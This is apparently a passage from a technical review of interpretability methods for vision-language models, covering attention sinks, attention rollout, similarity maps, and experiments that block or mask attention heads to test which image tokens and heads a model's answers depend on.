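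Scores rose on every benchmark for all six models, usually by a small amount. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE and from 78.5% to 78.6% on VQAv2. Its largest relative gain was on MMVP, from 3.3% to 9.3%. MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP struggles to tell apart. When the researchers redistributed attention in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero.

These gains show that the model could use more information from ordinary patches, but not that visual sinks are useless. The visual sinks kept 40% of their attention, and much of the extra attention may have come from text sinks.

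### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

Some sinks form before the image reaches the language model. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that image encoders develop a few tokens with unusually long vectors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *When Sinks Help or Hurt* that these tokens tend to appear in background areas with little content and hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to hold this information instead, which made the patches' feature maps cleaner and objects easier to find in them.

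Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, traced such tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder into its language model. The tokens still attracted attention there, but their large values were in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263 instead of 1415 and 2533, so a filter that checks only 1415 and 2533 can miss them. The table combines Choi and colleagues' average counts with Luo and colleagues' attention shares.

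| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Encoder sinks | Language-model sinks | Other image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they form | Vision encoder | Layer 2 of the language model | – |
| Number per image | 2.6 | About 7 | About 567 |
| Average attention per token | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% |

Multiplying the counts by the shares gives a total close to 100%, so the shares probably refer to attention within the image. If so, about ten sinks hold only roughly 12% of that attention, but each is seven or eight times as bright as an average patch.

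The location of encoder sinks depends on the encoder. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a blog post, reports that CLIP's patch sinks vary from image to image, while SigLIP's always occupy the same four patches in the bottom-left corner. DINOv2's sinks are in the top-left corner, where patches received about 80 times as much attention as they would if attention were spread evenly. When the researchers exchanged the position vectors of the corner and centre patches, the centre patches received this attention instead, so it had almost nothing to do with what the patches showed.

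### Waste or summaries of the scene

Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything useful. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) consider them redundant. They averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images, compared these averages between images, and found cosine similarities above 0.99. When they removed both kinds of sink from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input, its average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8, and no category of questions lost more than 0.1 points.

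They also describe "dead" tokens, which are alike across images, as sinks are, but attract little attention. Sinks and dead tokens together make up about 40% of the image tokens, and the model could work without any of them.

Luo and colleagues see encoder sinks as summaries of the scene. They cut image tokens off from all attention inside the language model and decoded each into words. In 300 pictures of cats, the sinks were strongly associated with "cat", much more so than other tokens. With only the encoder sinks as visual input, the model did well on questions about simple images, but it did better without the sinks on detailed questions about complex images.

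Their maps of which patches attend to a sink are weaker evidence because they show where the sink's information goes, not where it came from.

Choi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of both kinds of sink, using computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. The classifiers predicted the number, size, colour and shape of the objects better from sinks than from five random ordinary tokens, especially in the early and middle layers. The advantage was largest for the number of objects, which no single patch could show.

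This is consistent with the near-identical cosines. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are still 8 degrees apart, so each has a component perpendicular to the other that is 14% of its own length. Because encoder sinks are unusually long vectors, that component can be large enough for a classifier to detect.

The removal results are also compatible with the sinks holding useful content. A few sinks can be enough to answer a question about the whole scene without being necessary, because hundreds of other tokens show the same scene. On Fan and colleagues' benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 evidently had enough information without the sinks.

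Sinks may still matter for some tasks. Choi and colleagues rescaled the keys of encoder sinks and of all other image tokens, one layer at a time, and kept the best of 11 settings for each task. Accuracy rose by up to 6.5 points on fine-grained perception but fell by up to 4.3 points on coarse perception, even with the best settings. Choosing the settings on the test questions inflates the gains. The losses are also hard to interpret because every setting weakened at least one of the two groups, so the unchanged model was not among the options.

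*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) describes another way a sink could affect an answer. When most tokens attend strongly to the same sink, its value vector adds nearly the same contribution to all of them. The researchers suppressed the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles video, sound and text, by zeroing the largest coordinate of its key, and accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. The sink in this model is typically a structural token such as the first one, so the result may not extend to image patches.

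On either view, a bright sink token in a patch of sky is not evidence that the model used the sky. If the token holds a summary of the scene, the answer may depend on it, but the information in that summary could come from anywhere in the photograph.

### Sinks in rollout

Liang and colleagues computed rollout for six text models on two texts. In every model, nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for the two texts looked alike. Three of the models have no causal mask, so this pattern can't be due only to the first token absorbing weight under such a mask.

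They explain the pattern by expanding the product. Apart from a constant factor, rollout is

$$\prod_{\ell}(A^{(\ell)} + I) = I + \sum_{\ell} A^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell < m} A^{(m)}A^{(\ell)} + \dots,$$

with later layers on the left. The first sum covers routes with one attention step, the second covers routes with two, and so on. In a model with 28 layers, only 28 of about 268 million routes have a single step, and the average route has 14, so a sink has many chances to take weight. Unlike the first token under a causal mask, a visual sink doesn't keep all its weight, because it also attends to earlier tokens, but it receives a new share from later tokens at every layer.

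To compare these maps numerically, Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize 1,000 sentences from the maps of four models and tested it on maps from a fifth, Qwen2-1.5B. The classifier identified 27.9% of the sentences from rollout, 52.6% from a plain average of the layers' attention and 76.5% from the three-step routes alone. Chance is 0.1%, so rollout retained some information about the text, at least after the researchers set extreme values to zero. Differences between the models' maps also lower the scores, so sinks may not fully explain rollout's lower score.

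Vision-language models have a similar problem in their early and late layers. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) compared the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention under different questions about the same image. In the early and late layers, these were largely the same tokens. In the middle layers, attention changed with the question, with more on a menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and more on a clock for a question about the time. Since rollout relies mostly on the last few layers, it emphasizes attention that depends little on the question.

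### Sinks in similarity maps

The large coordinates that mark a sink can also distort a similarity map. A score of 51.6, which Kang and colleagues report in their example, means that one coordinate accounts for

$$\frac{51.6^2}{4096} = 65\%$$

of the hidden state's squared length. All the other coordinates together have only 59% of its length. If the patch would otherwise have a cosine of 0.30 with an ordinary word, the sink coordinate reduces this to about 0.18. The word's own value in that coordinate then raises or lowers the result slightly. The patch would look less like the word than its content suggests.

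The distortion is larger when the chosen text token is itself a sink, such as a punctuation mark at the end of the prompt. If the text token and an image sink both have scores above 50 in the same coordinate, with the same sign, that coordinate alone gives them a cosine of more than 0.6, and the map would highlight the sinks. Fan and colleagues found a similar case in LLaVA-1.5, where the visual sinks and the start token pointed in almost the same direction after the second layer.

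The same researchers found that, at the input, the word vectors closest to encoder and language-model sinks were those of the fragments "igh" and "jav". None of these experiments measures how much sinks change a word's similarity map.

Ordinary tokens may be affected too. Yoo and colleagues found that the sink coordinates of Qwen2.5-Omni were large for many tokens, and that most tokens in deeper layers passed the threshold of 20. In a hidden state of 3,584 numbers, a token that passes this threshold has at least 11% of its squared length in a single coordinate. A simple correction would be to set the known sink coordinates to zero before taking the cosine, provided they carry no information about the image.

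### Removing sinks from a map

The most direct remedy is to drop the sink tokens, which Kang and colleagues suggest to make attention maps more reliable. This assumes that the detector finds the right tokens, which depends on the model. When Yoo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni whether a helicopter was visible, the detector marked the helicopter's own tokens as sinks, so dropping them would have removed the evidence from the map. In LLaVA-1.5, the detector can make the opposite error and leave encoder sinks in the map.

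Even if a detector identifies sinks correctly, leaving them out of the map can hide a real dependence if the answer used the scene summary in an encoder sink. Rescaling the remaining patches' attention to add up to 1 is also misleading, because it suggests that those patches would have received the sink's attention in its absence. When Fan and colleagues actually removed the language-model sinks, the attention moved to text sinks in the system prompt.

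With rollout, the map depends on when the sinks are dropped. Deleting them from the finished map removes the bright spots, but not the weight that passed through them to earlier tokens. Deleting them from each layer's matrix before multiplying removes that weight too, but the map is then computed from attention matrices the model didn't use.

Subtracting the map of a neutral prompt needs no detector. The user computes one map for "What colour is the bus?" and another for "Describe the image", subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. This assumes that sinks receive the same attention under both prompts and that the neutral prompt doesn't draw attention to the evidence.

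The second assumption can easily fail, since a description of the photograph would probably mention the bus. In an invented example, the sink, the bus and the road have values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 for the question, and 0.30, 0.08 and 0.01 for the description. Subtraction leaves 0, 0.02 and 0.01. The sink disappears, but the bus is now only twice as bright as the road, when before it was five times as bright. If the sink's value for the description had been 0.25, subtraction would have left it at 0.05, still the brightest spot.

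Song and Yoo's results partly support the first assumption, because they show that the most-attended tokens in early and late layers stay the same across questions. Song and Yoo didn't measure whether the amounts of attention also stay the same, and they didn't test subtraction. Decomposed Attention Fusion uses a closely related background subtraction, but its tests measured only object outlines.

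A map can be built from selected attention heads without altering individual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues selected the heads that attended mostly to ordinary patches. Blocking visual information in these heads reduced performance on POPE more than blocking it in random heads, while blocking it in the unselected heads made little difference. A map built from the selected heads therefore has some causal support on this task.

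It can still leave out heads that matter. Yoo and colleagues removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and measured the effect on questions about video and sound. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the overall result by 1.4%, while removing one with a score of 0.78 worsened it by 3.9%. A head's attention to sinks was therefore a poor guide to its importance in that model. Localization heads are selected more strictly, but that selection doesn't test their effect on the answer either.

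## Blocking and altering attention inside the model

An attention map shows which image tokens a model attended to while answering. To test whether that attention mattered, researchers change the attention weights during a run and check whether the answer changes. Unlike deleting pixels, this leaves the image intact, and it can block one path for information through the model without blocking others.

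### The dispute over attention in text models

In 2019, three papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a text model's predictions. Most of the models processed the text with a recurrent network and combined the word vectors in a single attention layer, so each prediction had one set of weights.

Jain and Wallace (2019) kept a trained model fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but barely changed the prediction. They often found such weights. They argued that if very different weights give nearly the same prediction, the original weights can't be the only explanation for it.

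Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Erasing the highest weight often left the class unchanged. When they erased weights from the highest down, they often had to erase many before the class changed. They tended to need fewer erasures when they ranked the weights using gradients.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that an alternative set of weights doesn't make the original set uninformative, because a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without checking whether a single model would produce them all. When they trained models to make the same predictions with different attention, the new weights were worse than the originals at guiding a simpler classifier.

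Redundancy explains part of the disagreement. If forty patches show the same red paint on a bus and have the same value vector, moving attention from some of them to others leaves the head's output unchanged. Every resulting map would still correctly highlight the bus. If attention could move from the bus to the sky without changing the answer, that would be much stronger evidence against the map.

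The numbers from these experiments don't apply to vision-language models, which have hundreds of attention heads in dozens of layers, but the same problem does. A bright patch may be unnecessary for the answer, and this can't be determined from the map alone.

### Replacing attention weights with noise

In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the alternative-weights experiment on vision-language models. They replaced learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, and report equal or better performance on most datasets. According to the lay summary, they replaced only some of the scores, with noise in selected layers, although the abstract suggests they replaced all of them.

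Their explanation involves what each part of a layer adds to the hidden states. They put the hidden states of all tokens into one matrix and measure how many directions it effectively uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which give the strength of each direction, and $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_k \sigma_k$, this number is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

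Two equally strong directions give a value of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The researchers also compare the directions themselves before and after each update. In an analysis of 15 models, attention mostly rearranged information within directions already in use, while the feed-forward parts added new ones. Attention rollout leaves out the feed-forward parts, so by this account it omits the main source of new content.

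A head with random attention weights still reads from the image. If 40 of 576 patches show the bus, a head that spreads its attention almost evenly over the image places about 7% of that attention on the bus. The noise experiment therefore shows that the exact weights in the altered layers hardly mattered, but not that the model could answer without reading the image. A heatmap shows only the exact weights, so if noise can replace a layer's weights without affecting the answer, a map of that layer is little help in finding what the answer depended on.

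### How attention blocking works

Attention blocking prevents chosen tokens from reading chosen other tokens at all. Before the softmax, the researcher sets the query-key score to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number, for every reading token $i$ in a target set $T$ and every token $j$ in a source set $S$:

$$z_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S.$$

The softmax turns the blocked scores into weights of zero and increases the remaining weights so that the total is still 1. Suppose the answer position puts 0.3 of its attention on the image, 0.5 on the question and 0.2 on the start token. Blocking the image raises the other two weights to 0.71 and 0.29. If the answer changes, the cause could be the missing image or the extra attention to the question and start token, which is one reason to compare the result with random blocking.

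Researchers can block attention in only certain layers or heads. Blocking attention between one pair of token groups at a time shows which steps the information passes through to reach the answer.

### The route through the question

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used blocking to trace image information through four LLaVA models. They chose six types of question from GQA, with 570 to 1,000 examples of each, and used only questions that the model answered correctly. The model had to choose between two attributes, categories or positions, compare objects, check whether objects were present, or name an attribute without being given options.

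For each layer, they blocked attention in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.36 is a 60% drop, though the model may still give the same answer. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Blocked attention | Where the effect was largest | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From question tokens to the image | Layers 0–4 | About 60%, averaged over all six types |
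| From question tokens to the image | Around layer 10 | About 21%, averaged over four types; less for the other two |
| From the answer position to the question | Middle layers | Up to about 30%, when choosing between attributes |
| From the answer position to the image | – | Little, with a slight effect on questions without options |
| From the answer position to itself | – | Negligible |

In this model, information moves from the image to the question tokens in the early layers, and from there to the answer position in the middle layers. For the street photograph, the hidden states of "colour" and "bus" would then contain information about the bus's paint, and the answer position would hardly need to attend to the bus's image tokens.

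Zhang and colleagues then split the image tokens into those that overlap the labelled objects in the question and the rest. Blocking attention to the rest caused most of the early drop, while blocking attention to the object tokens caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the model first processes the whole scene and then the relevant objects in particular.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported. The rest of the image usually has many more tokens than the objects, and it probably includes most encoder sinks. The test had no control that matched the number of tokens, so the early drop may partly reflect how many were cut off from the question.

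The researchers applied the logit lens to the answer position at every layer to see when the answer appeared. The probability of the right answer in lowercase, such as "up", rose from near zero to between 20 and 70% around the middle layers, then fell as the capitalized form, "Up", replaced it. The answer was largely determined by the halfway point, and the later layers capitalized it.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, which they asked to describe 80 photographs. The words of the request made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the generated text, even though "describe the image" contains no information about what the photographs show.

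They used another language model to compare the objects named in each original description with those named when they blocked attention. The model computed an F1 score, which combines the share of the original objects that remained with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. Two descriptions with the same content would score only about 0.8, because it's often unclear what counts as the same object.

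When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4. The model could use only the image information already in the request's tokens, which included a general summary of the scene but lacked many details. It still recognized a black cat in a sink but missed the tap and the toothpaste, and in another photograph it described a marine's white cap as black.

When the request tokens couldn't attend to the image, the score fell to zero, although the generated tokens could still attend to it directly. In the examples shown, the model output an apology and a statement that it couldn't describe images. The zero may understate how much information the direct route could carry. The lack of any sign of an image in the request's hidden states may have triggered a refusal before the model used that route.

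The two studies differ on which layers need attention to the image. InternVL2-76B scored 0.75 to 0.81 when its text tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of its layers, so it hardly needed that attention in the early layers. LLaVA-1.5-13B had its largest drop when the question tokens couldn't attend to the image in layers 0 to 4. The studies also use different measures, and a model can lose much of its confidence and still name the same objects.

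### Where the route changes

Direct attention to the image matters more when the answer requires details. Some objects disappeared from InternVL2's descriptions when this attention was blocked. For these objects, Kaduri and colleagues mapped the attention to the image from the words that had originally named them. In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one token of it for almost 73% of 231 objects. This doesn't show that the model needed that exact point, but together with the missing details it suggests that the model drew those details directly from the image.

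They also tested how much information each route held. After the model had processed a request to describe an image, they asked it yes-or-no follow-up questions while keeping only some of the original tokens. It answered 61% correctly with only the request's tokens, 62% with only the 2% of image tokens that had received the most attention, and 77% with both, compared with 85% for the full image. Guessing gives about 50%, so neither set was much use alone. Combining them helped because they held partly different information.

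Gupta and colleagues had four models name a fruit and then answer an unrelated sum. They blocked attention to the image when the model had to name the fruit. In one version, only the current token lost access to the image. In the other, every token after the image lost access, so the information couldn't arrive indirectly through the question or the earlier words of the answer either. Closing this indirect route had different effects on different models.

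| Fruit named correctly (%) | No blocking | Current token blocked | All tokens after the image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

In the two 7-billion-parameter models, blocking the indirect route reduced accuracy by a further 18 percentage points, so other tokens had been passing on information about the fruit. In the 3-billion-parameter model, blocking it made almost no difference. The smallest model did worse with the indirect route open, because its answers more often stated that there was no fruit or used a noun from the sum, as in "the fruit in the image is money".

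The remaining accuracy doesn't measure how well the models could still use the image during blocking, because LLaVA-OneVision 7B often guessed apple or banana and the Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves once the blocking ended. The scorer accepted one answer that first denied the fruit was oranges and then described a close-up of oranges.

These models relied on direct attention more than LLaVA-1.5-13B did in the GQA experiment. The format may be one reason, since a model that starts with "The fruit in the image is" writes several words before the name, while a model answering a GQA question has to give the answer immediately. Blocking the image while the models wrote those opening words didn't reduce accuracy.

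Whether the question includes answer options may also matter. If a question asks whether a door is made of wood or metal, the hidden state of the word "wood" can absorb information about the door. The slight direct effect that Zhang and colleagues found was on questions without options. So a model may rely more on direct attention to answer "What colour is the bus?" than to answer "Is the bus red or blue?"

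### The indirect route in a heatmap

A map of the answer position's raw attention to the image leaves out image information that reaches the answer position through the question tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the direct attention shown in the map would have little effect on most answers. The map may still be bright on the bus, because attention to the right place doesn't necessarily contribute to the answer.

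Rollout includes the indirect route from the answer position to an image patch through a text token. Suppose that in the last of two layers, the answer position puts 0.02 of its attention on a bus patch and 0.4 on the word "bus", and that in the first layer, the word puts 0.3 of its attention on the same patch. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which halves these weights. The direct route from the last layer then adds at most 0.01 to the patch's value, while the route through the word adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Rollout therefore correctly gives the patch more weight than the 0.02 it gets from the last layer's raw attention.

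But the value is 0.03 whether the word received information about the bus's colour, its position or only the fact that it's a vehicle. Only the colour information helps answer a question about colour. Rollout can't separate the general information that reaches the question in the early layers from the information about the bus that reaches it later.

Rollout also weights the layers badly for this purpose. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, information from the question reaches the answer position in the middle layers, roughly 20 layers before the end. As with the localization heads, half-and-half mixing leaves almost no weight on the answer position by the time rollout has traced back to those layers. The map still includes routes through the question, but they mostly begin in the last layers, where the model handles details such as capitalization.

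It might be better to start with the question tokens' attention in the layers where blocking that attention changes the answer. Choosing those layers would take a few blocking runs, and the resulting map's scores would still need a deletion test.

### Which attention heads the answer needs

Researchers also use blocking to test individual heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined scores that identify "visual heads", the attention heads that supposedly connect a question to the right part of the image. Each score sums a head's attention from a chosen text token, called the reading token, to all the image tokens in a region known to be relevant, then averages these sums over the reading tokens and many examples. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they varied the reading tokens (the last token of the prompt, all the words of the query, or the generated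 answer), the query (identifying a panel by its position or an object by its name) and the images (comics or photographs). For each of the 12 combinations, they kept the 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of the total.

The selected heads depended heavily on these choices. When one choice was changed at a time, switching between comics and photographs left a median of 84 of the 100 heads in place. Changing the kind of query left 55, and changing the reading tokens left 49. Two papers that report a model's visual heads can therefore be describing mostly different heads.

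To test whether the model needed a set of heads, the researchers showed it a photograph with a four-option question and blocked those heads from attending to the image. They measured how far the probability of the correct letter fell and subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph. The table shows this difference for the heads selected by attention from the words of queries such as "Find the truck."

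| Tokens blocked from attending to the image | Selected heads | Random heads, average |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.126 | 0.000 |
| Image tokens | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| Question and answer options | 0.140 | −0.004 |
| Last prompt token | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The whole effect came from blocking the heads at the question and the answer options. Blocking the same heads at the last prompt token, where many attention maps start, changed nothing. This could be partly because the selection favoured heads that attend to the image from the query, but blocking heads selected for their attention from the last token had no effect there either.

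This agrees with the GQA results, but the same reservation about answer options applies. The object's name was always among the options, so the model could match the name to the image before it reached the last token. The experiment also left hundreds of other heads unchanged, and these could still attend to the image from the last token.

The effect is moderate. Blocking all the selected heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.995 to about 0.88 in a repeat run, so the model still usually got the right answer.

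### Random controls and forced attention

Blocking 100 heads could damage a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the image region, so a test needs a good control. Kadir and Sonntag replaced each selected head with a random one from the same layer and repeated this 20 times. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected set, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This isn't low enough for 12 combinations, because one of them could easily reach it by chance. The researchers therefore drew 250 random sets for the two strongest combinations. Both exceeded all 250, were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average, and remained significant after a correction for the 12 tests.

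Other controls rule out simpler explanations. Random heads that also attended to the image as much as the selected ones didn't reproduce the effect. Sets of heads chosen to disrupt the model, including whole layers and 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025.

The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, so the model could do this task without their attention to the image. This is a problem for any map that averages raw attention over heads, because these heads contribute the most brightness. Only 38 to 48 of them were also in each of the four sets that used the words of the query, so high attention to the image is a poor sign that the answer depends on that attention.

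The results were different when the researchers forced attention towards part of the image instead of blocking it. They arranged four photographs in a grid, made the selected heads attend to only one, and checked whether the model's answer matched that photograph. No selected set did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The set with the strongest blocking effect scored 0.148, and the random sets it was compared with averaged 0.147.

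Individual random sets of heads ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 on this test, so comparing the selected heads with a single random set could make almost any selection look special or useless. Forcing attention shows that a head can change an answer when it is overridden, but the head may not do so normally. The test added 10,000 to the attention scores, far outside their normal range. A small trial with weaker changes suggested that some selected sets might then stand out.

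Smaller, well-timed changes to attention can improve answers. Gupta and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision 7B an image and a caption that conflicted about how two objects were placed, and asked it to state both versions. Increasing attention to the image or the caption at the first word of each relation raised the share of fully correct answers from 21.3% to 49.8%, so the model could use the image better than it normally did. Increasing attention to the image throughout lowered the share to 8.6%.

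### Visual retrieval heads

Other heads have a much larger effect when the model has to give an object's location. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around a described object and scored each head by how much attention it sent to that object while the model wrote the coordinates. They call the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

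Masking the top 20 visual retrieval heads, about 2% of all heads, greatly reduced accuracy in all eleven models tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a correct box for 86.0% of descriptions with 20 random heads masked, but for only 7.5% with these heads masked. Its boxes were still valid but in the wrong place, which suggests that the heads help to find the object and that masking them doesn't simply break the model.

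The same heads mattered for questions that didn't ask for a box. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, which Kadir and Sonntag also studied.

| Test | No masking | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (VAW) | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Spatial reasoning (Spatial457) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

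Park and colleagues also masked the localization heads that Kang and colleagues had used to find objects but had not tested for their effect on the answer. This reduced accuracy much less. A head can therefore map an object very well even when the model relies mainly on other heads to locate it.

In their example images, the average attention of all heads highlighted the described object, but most of the highlighting disappeared when they left out the 20 visual retrieval heads. The useful part of a plain average can therefore come from a small minority of heads. These maps show attention from the generated coordinates, so they don't contradict the noisy averages that Kang and colleagues found when reading from the last text token.

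The two 2026 studies disagree about which tokens to use when looking for important heads. Park and colleagues found the heads with the largest effect by measuring attention from the generated answer, and prompt tokens gave weaker results. Kadir and Sonntag got their strongest results from the query words. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. A model that writes four coordinates can attend to the image before each number, while a model that answers with one letter has done most of its processing before it writes anything.

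Kadir and Sonntag also criticize the earlier study for comparing its heads with only one random set. This matters less when the effect is as large as a fall from 86.0% to 7.5%, and masking random heads had little effect in all eleven models. But testing one random set doesn't rule out that masking some other 20 heads from the same layers would do similar damage.

Blocking results also vary between models. Kadir and Sonntag repeated their blocking test on five more models, selecting heads separately for each. In four of them, heads selected by attention from the last prompt token scored no higher than 0.024. In Qwen3.5-9B, heads selected this way scored 0.223, about as high as those selected from the query or the answer. A rule for choosing heads in one model may fail in the next version of the same family.

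The importance of a few heads is compatible with the noise experiment by Xi and colleagues, because all but a small part of a model's attention may be replaceable. Rollout averages that small part together with the rest.

### Whether object information stays in place

A similarity map assumes that the image tokens at the bus's position hold the information about the bus. The vision encoder and the language model could have moved that information to other tokens, in which case the tokens that light up over the bus would be the wrong ones to examine.

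Neo and colleagues, who had used the logit lens on LLaVA's image tokens, tested this by replacing image tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. When they replaced the tokens at an object's position, the model's accuracy at identifying the object fell by more than 70%. Much of the information the model needed was therefore still at that position. They also concluded that this information moves directly from the image tokens to the answer position, which fits the direct route better than the route through the question.

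Blocking attention gives similar evidence without altering the tokens. Kadir and Sonntag placed four photographs in a grid, each covering its own 7 by 7 block of image tokens, and asked the model a multiple-choice question about which of four objects was shown. Only one was in the grid. They hid either that object's block or another block of the same size from the selected heads, and compared the probability of the correct letter in the two cases.

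For the heads selected by attention from queries such as "Find the truck.", hiding the right block lowered the probability by 0.33 to 0.38 more than hiding another block. Greying out the photograph instead gave a difference of 0.716, so about half of the possible effect came from these heads attending to tokens at the object's position. The rest may have come through other heads or from tokens outside the block, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

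This layout makes it easy for information about each photograph to stay in that photograph's tokens, because the four photographs are unrelated and have space between them. In an ordinary street scene, the encoder is more likely to spread information about the bus to the tokens for the road and buildings around it. Removing an object's tokens can show that the other tokens didn't hold enough information about the object for the model to answer, but they may still have held some.

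These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for similarity maps. They show that information about an object is often present at its position and that the model uses it from there. An image token's cosine similarity with the word "bus" may or may not reflect that information. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the tokens with the highest similarity and comparing the effect with blocking the same number of random tokens.
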